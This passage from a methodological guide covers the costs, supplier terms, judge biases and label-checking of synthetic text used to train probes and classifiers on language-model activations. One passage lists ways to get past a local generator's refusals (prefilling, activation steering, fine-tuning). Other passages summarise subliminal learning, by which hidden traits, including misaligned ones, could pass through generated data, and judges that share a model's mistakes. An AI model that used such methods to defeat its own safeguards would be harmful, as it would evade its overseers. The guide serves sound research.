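| Llama 3.3 70B, rented H100, 190 tokens/s | – | $1.32 | $450 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, rented H100, 1,900 tokens/s | – | $0.13 | $45 |
| Qwen3-30B, own RTX 5090, electricity only | – | $0.03 | $10 |

These figures exclude the cost of judging and labour. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as Sonnet 5.5, so each OpenAI model would cost the same as its counterpart for both jobs.

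For the conversations, the most expensive option costs about $6 more than the least expensive. At $60 an hour, that pays for six minutes of a researcher's time, while reading 100 of the conversations at one minute each would cost $100. It therefore makes sense to choose the generator that gives the best probe. The choice of generator mattered in Checkervarty's instruction-following experiments.

Generating the stories with Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as with Haiku 5.5, and the $1,570 difference would pay for 26 hours of work. A pilot of 1,000 usable stories from each model would cost about $8 for Fable and 10 cents for Haiku, so running one makes sense before generating the full set.

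Reasoning could raise these estimates considerably. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each 300-token text produces more than four times as many output tokens as one that writes only the text, and companies usually charge for all of them.

Long prompts can also cost more than the text they produce. At Sonnet 5.5's standard price, a 5,000-token prompt with a detailed definition and many examples costs $0.01, while a 300-token reply costs $0.003. Anthropic charges 5% of the normal Sonnet input price for text it has recently processed and stored, although storing it costs at least 25% extra the first time. Together AI's discount for repeated input covers a prompt only up to the first token that differs from an earlier one, so putting the fixed definition first and the changing topic last lets the discount cover more of the prompt.

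### When local generation pays

Suppose it takes four hours to set up a local generator, at a cost of $240. For the stories, the break-even numbers are:

| Hosted alternative | Local at 190 tokens/s | Local at 1,900 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, batch | 43,000 stories | 32,000 stories |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, batch | Never | 140,000 stories |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | Never | Never |
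| Llama 3.3 70B, hosted by Parasail | Never | Never |

This comparison assumes that Llama's stories are as useful as the alternative's and as likely to pass the checks, which is doubtful when the alternative is a much stronger model. The last row avoids this problem because it compares Llama with Llama. To match Parasail's price, a $4-an-hour GPU would have to produce about 2,100 tokens per second. Hosting companies probably reach such speeds by handling many users' requests at once, unless they get their hardware much more cheaply. A researcher who rents a GPU and sends it one request at a time will pay far more per story than a hosting company would charge.

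However, researchers who train probes already have much of what they need to generate text locally. Companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of closed models, so these researchers usually have to study an open-weight model on hardware they control. If the same model can write the training text, setting it up might take one extra hour instead of four. The break-even number against Fable 5.2 then falls from 43,000 to about 11,000 stories. If the researcher has already paid for a machine that would stand idle overnight, the extra hours cost little or nothing. Someone training a text classifier doesn't get these savings because they don't need activations.

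Generating the text can be a small part of the budget, as it was in the high-stakes probe project. Generating the full training set took about three hours, with up to 100 requests to the hosted generator at a time. Computing Llama-3.3-70B's activations required two H100s and about 400 gigabytes of memory. Training a probe on the stored activations took up to two hours on one A100, and storing all the datasets and activations cost less than $10 a month.

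The researchers spent about $7,000 on computing, including failed experiments, relabelling and debugging. The training set contained roughly 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. Generating them would cost $120 at the GPT-4o rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, less than 2% of the total, even assuming a generous 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per message. The most expensive debugging was for the text monitors they fine-tuned to compare with the probes.

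### What rejected drafts add

An acceptance rate of 80% may be too optimistic for a small generator with a strict prompt. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes a replication of the emotion study that used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on one consumer GPU. The model had to write one story for each of 12 emotions on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion, plus some neutral dialogues. The replication discarded 493 of the 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

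Only 709 of the 1,200 stories (59%) remained. At that rate, producing the 205,200 stories would take about 347,000 drafts instead of 256,500, and the cost of the slower rented H100 would rise from $450 to about $610.

The losses also varied by emotion, leaving between 41 and 91 usable stories for each. At these rates, getting 1,200 usable stories per emotion would take about 1,300 drafts for the easiest emotion and 2,900 for the hardest. The program should therefore keep requesting stories for each emotion until it has enough usable ones, instead of requesting the same number for all.

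A cheap generator usually still costs less than an expensive one after rejections, if a program or an inexpensive judge does the checking. If 59% of Haiku 5.5's stories and all of Fable 5.2's were accepted, the stories would still cost $27 from Haiku and $1,272 from Fable. A simple word search can find most stories that name their emotion.

The result is different when people check the drafts. At one minute per draft and $60 an hour, each check costs $1. Checking enough drafts to get 600 usable conversations would cost about $1,015 if 59% are accepted, but $632 if 95% are. A better generator could therefore save almost $400 in labour, while the most expensive option in the table costs $6 for this job.

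### Judging, and the price of human examples

Judging drafts can cost more than writing them, even when the judge is a language model. Suppose Sonnet 5.5 judges each draft in a batch job, reading 500 tokens and writing 100. That costs $0.001 per draft, or $0.75 for the conversations and $257 for the stories. Judging the stories would cost six times as much as having Parasail's Llama write them.

The difference was much greater in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), where a generator wrote conversations that each ended in two alternative replies, and a judge chose the better reply. At a hosting company's July 2026 prices, writing more than 100,000 of these pairs for a helpfulness task would cost $15.56, and judging them would cost $1,052.67. The judge was larger, with 32 billion parameters to the generator's 8 billion, but judging would cost more mainly because the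 judge voted 32 times on every pair.

One vote per pair would have cost about $33. On average, 92% of the judge's votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so the other 31 votes, which cost roughly $1,000, changed about 8% of the labels. Using 32 votes per pair would be affordable for a probe with 600 training examples, but for a very large set it would be cheaper to start with a few votes and add more only where they disagree.

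Each generated pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, including the judging. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human-labelled pair would cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowd workers. With $400, a researcher could buy about 39,000 generated helpfulness pairs or 307 human-labelled ones.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on generated or human pairs bought with the same budget. A judge compared the models' replies with reference replies. The generated pairs did at least as well as human ones at every budget where the researchers tested both, up to $1,000. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars, and Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human pairs overtook the generated ones on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000,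 and they never caught up on summarisation.

These results concern chat models, and a win rate does not measure whether a classifier or probe assigns the right label. A few hundred dollars bought tens of thousands of pairs, far more than most probes need. Still, the early plateau resembles the learning curves for probes and classifiers in the previous section. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the text, all written by one small model, caused the plateau.

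The price ratio of about 130 to 1 between human and generated pairs also matters less for small sets. At $1.30 each, 600 human examples would cost $780, or 13 hours of a researcher's time. Many projects could afford that, at least for a test set. Examples of rare or complicated behaviour would probably cost more.

### Buying hardware

Pan and colleagues calculated how long it takes for a GPU to pay for itself:

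months to break even = purchase price / (monthly hosted cost − monthly electricity)

The hosted cost is the price of running as many tokens through a closed model as the GPU can process in a month of working hours, with two-thirds counted as output. For example, Qwen3-30B on an RTX 5090 could process 114 million tokens a month. That many tokens would have cost about $808 with GPT-5, compared with about $15 for electricity locally, so the $2,000 card would pay for itself in 2.5 months.

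Compared with five closed models, open-weight models that fit on one RTX 5090 broke even in 0.3 to 3 months. Medium-sized models on one or two A100s took 2 to 34 months, and the largest, which needed four to sixteen A100s, took 4 to 69 months.

A researcher generating training text would rarely come close to these times, because the calculation assumes the GPU runs at full speed throughout every working day. An RTX 5090 could write the drafts for the 600 conversations in 21 minutes and those for the 205,200 stories in about five days of continuous running. Pan and colleagues also omit staff and maintenance costs, which they leave for future work.

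Hosted prices have fallen since then. Anthropic charges $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 but $20 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 in July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. At Haiku 5.5's standard price, 114 million tokens would cost $42, and the RTX 5090 would take 75 months to pay for itself.

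A local GPU takes even longer to break even against a hosted copy of the same open-weight model, a comparison that Pan and colleagues did not make. They calculated that running Llama 3.3 70B on a $15,000 A100 would break even with GPT-5 after 17.8 months. But Parasail would charge about $49 to run the same model on the 120 million tokens that the A100 could process in a month, and the A100's electricity would cost $11. The GPU would therefore take more than 32 years to pay for itself, or about two and a half years if it ran ten times as fast.

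Generating training text is therefore a poor reason to buy a GPU, unless the researcher needs the privacy or control that comes with it. Even someone who already owns an RTX 5090 for reading activations would save only about $26 by using it to write the stories, which is the value of about 25 minutes of the researcher's time. The electricity would cost $10, while Parasail would charge about $36 for the same number of tokens from Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size.

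## Keeping the generator independent of supplier, judge and studied model

Researchers who study an open-weight model can save time by also having it write the training text and perhaps check the labels. But then one model's tendencies affect the text, the labels and the activations, and its mistakes may go unnoticed. A hosted generator can separate these roles, but it makes the researcher depend on another company. The table shows what each kind of independence requires and whether each type of generator provides it.

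| Independent of | What this requires | Hosted closed generator | Local generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The researcher can keep using the same model for any topic and purpose | No | Mostly, but built-in refusals and licence terms remain |
| The judge | The generator and the judge make different mistakes | Only with an unrelated judge | Only with an unrelated judge |
| The studied model | A different model writes the text | Almost always | Only if the researcher runs a second model |
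| The classifier | The classifier and the generator have different base models | Usually | Only if the researcher chooses a different base model |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can change or withdraw its copy, but the researcher can move to another host or download the weights.

### Updates and withdrawn versions

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change while their version names stay the same. This could ruin a training set. Suppose a researcher generates the positive examples in March and the negative ones in May, and the company updates the model in April. Any difference in style between the two versions then correlates with the label, and a probe could learn to tell March text from May text. Requesting both classes in the same session, in random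 order, prevents this.

The contracts offer little protection. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 allows periodic updates and requires the company to give notice only if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A customer who receives notice has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. A change in how the model writes dialogue probably wouldn't count as a reduction. OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, adds a refund of unused fees if the company discontinues a service, but a refund doesn't help a customer finish a partly generated dataset.

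Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models in their comparison of human and generated data, partly so that no model would change during the study. They also wanted exact token counts and control over sampling settings, which hosted closed models don't always provide.

### What fixed weights make reproducible

Keeping the weights lets a researcher use the same generator years later, but it may not write the same text again. A language model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so an exact repeat needs the same random seed, prompt and settings. Even then the text may differ, because computers round the results of additions, and different hardware or a different batch size can change the order in which they add numbers. A tiny difference may change one token, and all the text after it can then change too.

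Baltes and colleagues cite work in which changes to prompt formatting alone shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A researcher should therefore record the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's), the numerical precision and the software version along with the prompt. Even when the generator's weights are fixed, outsiders often can't check whether it had already seen the test set, because many developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret.

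Another researcher can repeat the training of a probe with only the saved text, its labels and the studied model, even if the generator is no longer available. They would need the generator to extend the work, for instance by adding a new kind of example in the same style. Saving every text, including rejected drafts, takes little storage and prevents most of the damage if the generator is withdrawn.

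Poor records may be a bigger problem than changing models. Baltes and colleagues describe a review of 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. None of the results could be fully reproduced. Only five papers had shared enough to run the experiments, so the other 13 would have failed even if the models had never changed.

### Refusals and private data

Running a generator locally doesn't remove its refusals, because safety training changes the weights. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama-2 70B Chat to write more examples for ten classification tasks. Llama-2 produced none for the Danish offensive-language detection task. It may have refused, or its Danish may have been too weak. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' later work on hate speech, the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B produced usable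 text far more often than the closed Claude 3 Haiku.

A local generator gives the researcher more ways around a refusal: writing the first words of the reply, steering the activations or fine-tuning the model. Getting around a hosted generator's refusal may breach the contract. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass its "safety mitigations", and the company can suspend their accounts if they do. Projects that need toxic or dangerous examples should therefore ask the provider for permission first or generate them locally.

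Partial refusals are harder to notice than complete ones. If a generator declines only the most extreme requests, the remaining positive examples will be milder than the behaviour the detector has to catch. The researcher should count refusals for each class and each kind, and look at which requests the generator declined.

Privacy matters mainly when the prompts contain real text, for example when a generator rewrites users' conversations, and matters little when they contain only invented topics and a definition. OpenAI promises business customers that it won't use their content to improve its services without their agreement, though it may use the content to prevent abuse. It also forbids them to send protected health information without a separate healthcare contract. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks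 companies' legal documents. But for certain models that it designates, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety. Google distinguishes between paid and unpaid use of its Gemini models, and ConductAtlas reports that it may use content from the unpaid services to improve its products. Text sent to a local generator stays on the researcher's machine.

### Terms on training other models

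The main providers restrict what customers may train on generated text:

- OpenAI's agreement bars using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, "if these models are not distributed or made commercially available to third parties".
- Anthropic's customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless the company approves. ConductAtlas quotes this clause from the commercial terms, and Anthropic's terms for schools contain it too.
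- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the services to "develop models that compete with the Services".

The May 2025 agreement and the April 2026 government version contain the same OpenAI clause and exception. ConductAtlas lists a standard business agreement dated January 2026, so customers should check the wording that applies to them.

A linear probe is unlikely to break any of these rules. It is a few thousand numbers that work only with one model's activations, and it can't write text or answer questions. But none of the quoted clauses mentions probes, so this is an interpretation.

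A text classifier needs more care. OpenAI's exception clearly covers one that a research group keeps for its own use. If the group publishes the classifier, the exception no longer applies, but publication may still be allowed, because the main rule covers only models that compete with OpenAI. A classifier that sorts historical letters hardly competes, but one that detects harmful content might, since OpenAI offers its own moderation service. The quoted clauses from Anthropic and Google have no exception for classifiers, so whether they allow one depends on what counts as competing. Fine-tuning a chat model on text from a hosted model, perhaps to create a model that lies, is riskier than training a probe or a classifier.

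These rules come from agreements for businesses and developers. OpenAI's consumer terms also prohibit extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so a program that collects thousands of texts should use the paid API instead of the ChatGPT website.

Open-weight models also have licences. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that does not restrict the use of a model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 allows people to train other models on Llama's output, but anyone who distributes such a model must begin its name with "Llama".

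### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

A judge is meant to reject texts that don't fit their labels. Suppose 10% of a generator's drafts have the wrong label, and the judge accepts 90% of the correctly labelled drafts and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 drafts, it accepts 81 correct ones and one wrong one, so about 1.2% of the final labels are wrong. Now suppose a second judge shares most of the generator's errors and accepts 60% of the wrong drafts. It accepts six wrong drafts along with the same 81 correct ones, and the share of wrong labels rises to 6.9%. The second judge agrees with the generator on 87 drafts instead of 82, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would choose the worse judge.

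Models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Using a judge from another company is therefore sensible, but it solves only part of the problem.

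Judges also tend to favour text from models related to them. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), one model wrote training text for a smaller model, and a judge compared the smaller model's replies with those of a rival. Judges preferred models trained on text from a related generator. The judge and generator counted as related if they were the same model, if one was derived from the other, or if they belonged to the same family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges marked individual answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, and they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Neither study had judges check the labels of generated training text, so neither shows how many wrong labels a related judge would accept.

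The same problem can affect a test. In McKenzie and colleagues' work on high-stakes conversations, GPT-4o wrote the training messages and also rated the test conversations. A high score shows that the probe's predictions match GPT-4o's ratings of what is high-stakes. If GPT-4o underestimated certain dangers, the training text and the test labels could both contain that error, and the score wouldn't reveal it. Having people label a sample of the test set would reveal the error.

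Some evidence suggests that agreement between models is still informative. Baltes and colleagues summarise a study by Ahmed and colleagues that tested six models on ten software engineering labelling tasks. The models agreed with people more on tasks where they also agreed with one another, so low agreement is a good warning that a definition is unclear. Baltes and colleagues also describe a study in which a majority vote of three models was only slightly better than the best of the three, as one would expect if the models shared many of their errors.

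Banerjee and colleagues compared two judges from different companies, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B. On helpfulness, the judges agreed with each other in 84% of comparisons, while gpt-oss-20b agreed with two human annotators in 72% and 76%. The gap suggests a shared bias, but it disappears after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. The corrected figures were 0.44 between the judges and 0.43 and 0.50 with the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The human figures come from only 50 comparisons, and both annotators co-wrote the paper, so this is weak evidence for or against a shared bias.

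### Two generators crossed with two studied models

Researchers looking for the same concept in several models can give every model the same text or let each model write its own. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in one experiment. They replicated part of a study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. Then both models read both sets of stories.

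The researchers calculated a direction for each emotion at each layer and looked for the main ways in which the 171 directions differed. They compared the largest of these differences with human ratings of valence, which is how pleasant an emotion is, and the second largest with ratings of arousal, which is how much energy it involves. Anger and sadness, for example, are both unpleasant, but anger is higher in arousal. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer:

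| Studied model | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Valence appeared regardless of which model wrote the stories. In both studied models, the correlation with arousal was about twice as high with Gemma's stories, so it depended mostly on the writer. Using a model's own stories gave no apparent advantage. The average correlation with arousal was 0.32 when the models read their own stories and 0.33 when they read each other's, and the average for valence was 0.78 in both cases.

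Apertus's arousal correlation was 0.21 on its own stories and 0.45 on Gemma's, while Gemma's was 0.43 on its own. Testing each model only on its own stories could therefore have led a researcher to conclude that Gemma represents arousal better. Using one set of stories for both models avoids this mistake, but if Apertus had written that set, arousal would have seemed almost absent from both models.

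Some results did depend on the studied model. In Apertus, valence was nearly undetectable in the first half of the layers and then rose steeply. In Gemma, it was strongest before the middle and then fell sharply. Since these patterns appeared with both sets of stories, they probably reflect how the two models work.

The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories varied more in intensity, but they didn't analyse the text. Apertus's stories were also longer, at about 215 words compared with 144. Choosing the best of 31 or 40 layers inflates weak correlations, and the 0.21 for Apertus came from the first layer. A model with a low arousal figure may still represent arousal in a direction other than the second largest. The experiment used only two generators, so it can't show how much the results would vary across others.

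For concepts that a reader can recognise in a text, it is therefore best to use at least two fixed generators and give all their text to every studied model. If a result changes with the generator, it is partly due to the text. Generating a second set of this size costs little. Fixed generators don't work for concepts such as lying, where the studied model has to write the examples itself. There the researcher can fix the requests instead, and have a second model read the same replies as a control.

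### Hidden traits in generated text

A generator can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so about 60% of the time. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way.

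The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that if a small change to a model's weights gives it a trait, training a copy of the original model to imitate the changed model's output, on any subject, moves the copy's weights in a similar direction. There is no reason to expect this when the second model starts from different weights.

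Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to a small number of tokens at which models with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, as did small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts, which suggests that subliminal learning is fragile. But a model with any base could learn a preference that is visible in the meaning of the text.

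Subliminal learning poses little risk to a probe on a frozen model, because training the probe leaves the studied model unchanged, so that model cannot acquire the generator's traits. Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait did not transfer when they put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. The generated text may still contain patterns that correlate with the label, which the probe could use as a shortcut, but this problem is separate from subliminal learning.

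Fine-tuning a classifier from the generator's own base model is riskier, because it changes weights that the two models originally shared. The risk depends on what the classifier learns to imitate. In the owl experiment, the model learned to write the same numbers as the generator, whereas a classifier usually takes the text as input and learns to produce only a label. If the researcher chose the labels in advance, the classifier has little of the generator's output to imitate, but if a judge with the same base model assigned them, the classifier is imitating that judge directly. These experiments did not test such classifiers, so the danger is uncertain, but choosing a different base model avoids it with almost no extra effort.

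Generating text with the studied model is a greater concern when researchers fine-tune that model to create a behaviour, such as hiding a secret. If a prompted copy of the model wrote the training text, fine-tuning could transfer more of the prompt's effects than the researchers intended, and a probe might detect those extra effects instead of the behaviour.

### Whether mixing generators helps

Using several generators seems a natural way to avoid depending on one model's habits. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025, *Text Classification in the LLM Era*) had GPT-4, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B write equal amounts of training text for four classification tasks in eight languages. Simple classifiers trained on the pooled text were consistently more accurate than those trained on one generator's text.

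But the pooled sets were also three times as large. For a task with 60 possible labels, the pool had 13,500 examples in each language, compared with 4,500 from each generator. The extra examples could explain the whole improvement. A fair test would compare 13,500 examples from one generator with a pool of 4,500 from each of three generators.

The experiment gives better evidence that no generator is best at everything. On the 60-label task, accuracy was 53% with GPT-4's text and 40% with Qwen's, but on tweet sentiment Qwen's text was slightly ahead, at 51% against 50%. A researcher who can't run a pilot might mix generators simply to avoid relying on the worst one.

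In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) generated text with six open-weight models and four types of prompt. They trained a small model on this text and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label during training. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the confidence would be 0.67 and the variability 0.21. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, while ambiguous ones have high variability.

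The generators differed systematically on these measures, but the type of prompt had no consistent effect. This doesn't contradict the large gains from better prompts in earlier sections, because Lago and colleagues' prompts differed in whether they included examples and how difficult those examples were. None of them listed the kinds of situation to cover or assigned attributes such as topic and style. The measures also describe how easily a model learns the training text, not how well it does on real text.

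Their accuracy figures show that the best generator can depend on the test. Of the four generators, Gemma-3 12B gave the lowest accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, 38.3%, and Olmo-3 7B gave the highest, 43.0%. When the researchers tested the same classifiers on Yelp reviews, Gemma's text gave the highest accuracy, 44.1%, and Olmo's the lowest, 37.6%. Training on human-written text gave much higher accuracy, 58.1% on film reviews and 57.1% on Yelp reviews.

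The choice of generator explained little of the variation in how many examples Checkervarty's probes needed, though it had a larger effect on the final performance of some of them. Mixing generators would be most useful where their weaknesses differ, but it isn't certain to help. When Banerjee and colleagues mixed human-labelled and generated pairs, the result was usually worse than with the better source alone.

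Mixing generators can also create a new shortcut if they produce different proportions of positives and negatives. Suppose one generator writes 300 positives and 300 negatives, while another refuses most requests for positives and writes 40 positives and 300 negatives. About 88% of the second generator's texts are then negative, so a probe can lower its error by recognising that generator's style. Keeping equal numbers of positives and negatives from each generator removes this cue.

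A second generator may be more useful for testing than for training. The researcher can train a probe on one generator's text and test it on the other's, then swap the two. If the score drops sharply, the probe probably depends on how one generator writes. A good score is less conclusive, because generators share many writing habits that real users don't have.

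## Checking that the labels are right

A label can come from the prompt, or a judge model or a person can assign it after reading the finished text. If a researcher takes labels from the prompt and requests ten conversations in which the assistant ignores an instruction, all ten are labelled "does not follow" before anyone reads them. Either kind of label can be wrong, and a high test score doesn't rule out errors.

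### Labels from the prompt and labels from a reader

A label taken from the prompt is wrong when the generator writes something other than what the prompt specified. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions, then read 300 of the stories and found two failures. One story's situation implied exasperation but the story never showed it, and the other story showed guilt instead of perplexity.

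Failures are much more common when the generator resists the request, as in the hate-speech project described earlier.

A label assigned by a reader describes the text as written, but it depends on how the reader applies the definition. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, such as a judge giving different answers on different runs, from systematic ones, such as always misclassifying a certain topic. Model judges can also be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored legal reasoning lower than the human annotators did.

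It is safest to keep a text only if its intended label matches the checker's label. For the instruction-following test sets, Checkervarty kept a pair of replies only if GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both gave each reply its intended label. A text that fails the check should usually be deleted, not moved to the other class, because it may be a poor example of either class. For example, a story that merely implies exasperation doesn't clearly show exasperation or its absence.

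### Blind judges and Cohen's kappa

The easiest check is to use a judge that isn't shown the intended label, since it might simply accept that label. The judge should receive the definition and the text without the generation prompt, with positives and negatives in random order. For contrast pairs, it should receive one reply at a time, because a reply that mostly follows the instruction can look like a failure next to a perfect one.

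A second judge from a different developer may catch some of the first one's mistakes. To interpret their agreement, a researcher needs to know how often they would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, in the same proportions it actually used. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance.

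Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 texts. If each calls half of the texts positive, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. If each calls only ten texts positive, p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. In that case they agree on only five positives, and each has five more that the other calls negative. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a real example with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

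An overall kappa can hide poor agreement on one label. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappa with the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. Researchers should therefore calculate agreement for each kind of example as well as for the whole set.

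Two model judges can also agree with each other more often than either agrees with people. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research-integrity norms, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, and they agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. On a sample of 1,000 responses that people also labelled, GPT-5.5 matched the human consensus 90.8% of the time and Claude 91.5%. If the sample was typical, keeping only the responses on which the judges agreed would remove 3.7% of them, but roughly 7% of the rest would still conflict with the human consensus. Some of those conflicts may be human mistakes, since any two of the three annotators agreed only 90.5% to 93.2% of the time.

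### A judge's consistency with itself

Running the same judge several times measures how stable its labels are, not whether they are right. A judge that always preferred the longer reply, even when the shorter one was better, would be perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges with near-perfect consistency across repeated runs can still have a severe bias towards replies in a certain position.

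Banerjee and colleagues report both kinds of figure, but for different judges. Qwen-3-32B cast the 32 votes on each training pair, while gpt-oss-20b compared the trained models' replies with reference replies. The two human annotators labelled 50 of gpt-oss-20b's comparisons for each task. The figures in brackets are kappas:

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B's votes with its own majority | 91.9% | 88.1% |
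| The two people with each other | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| gpt-oss-20b with the first person | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| gpt-oss-20b with the second person | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b with another judge, Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The two people checked only gpt-oss-20b's work, so neither the 91.9% nor any figure in the table shows whether people would choose the same replies as Qwen-3-32B.

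The helpfulness column also shows why kappa is useful, because the two judges agreed more often than the two people did but had a lower kappa. The judges' figures imply a chance agreement of about 71%, compared with about 52% for the people, probably because both judges preferred the trained model's reply in most comparisons.

The two people agreed on 60% of the summarisation comparisons, but with only 50 comparisons the 95% interval is about 46% to 72%. People's agreement also varies greatly between tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, so if a judge disagreed with them by a large amount, the judge would probably be wrong. In the legal study, chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was only 0.09 to 0.14, so a single annotator's scores would have been a poor standard for testing a judge.

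### Confidence filters and ambiguous cases

A judge can also rate its confidence in each label, and the researcher can discard texts rated below a threshold. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their high-stakes messages this way. A rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean that 80% of such labels are right. To choose a threshold, the researcher can have people label some texts at each confidence level and see where the judge's errors become common.

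Discarding ambiguous texts makes training labels cleaner, but it also makes a test easier than real traffic. Suppose 70% of real messages are clear and 30% are ambiguous, and a detector gets 98% of the clear ones and 65% of the ambiguous ones right. Its accuracy would be 98% on a filtered test but about 88% on real traffic (0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 65%).

Requiring two judges to agree has a similar effect, even without confidence ratings. In *SciIntBench*, the judges agreed on 92.4% of responses to covert requests, compared with 96.3% overall. Keeping only the agreed cases would remove responses to covert requests at about twice the average rate, and a detector may most need to catch these. In a test set, it is better to keep the ambiguous texts, have several people label them, and report the detector's scores on clear and ambiguous texts separately. If people can't agree on a text, the definition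 may need another sentence.

### Reading a random sample

Judges may share mistakes, so people should read a random sample as well. Hollowell found that 298 of 300 stories clearly depicted the intended emotion, a pass rate p of 99.3%. The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work well this close to 100%. It gives 98.4% to 100.3%, and the upper limit is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

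(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 97.6% to 99.8%. Among all 205,200 stories, that would mean between about 400 and 4,900 failures.

This interval accounts only for sampling error. Hollowell did all the coding alone, so there is no way to tell how often another reader would have disagreed. Hollowell was also asked whether each story depicted its labelled emotion, and it is easier to agree with a given label than to name the same emotion when asked what the character feels. The sample contained ten stories for each of 30 emotions, and Claude may have written less well about some of the other 141.

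A small sample can reveal a bad prompt but can't establish that the labels are nearly perfect. If a reader finds five wrong labels in 100 texts, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is about 2% to 11%. Measuring a 5% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 texts. A researcher who wants separate error rates for positives and negatives, or for each kind of text, needs about that many texts from each group.

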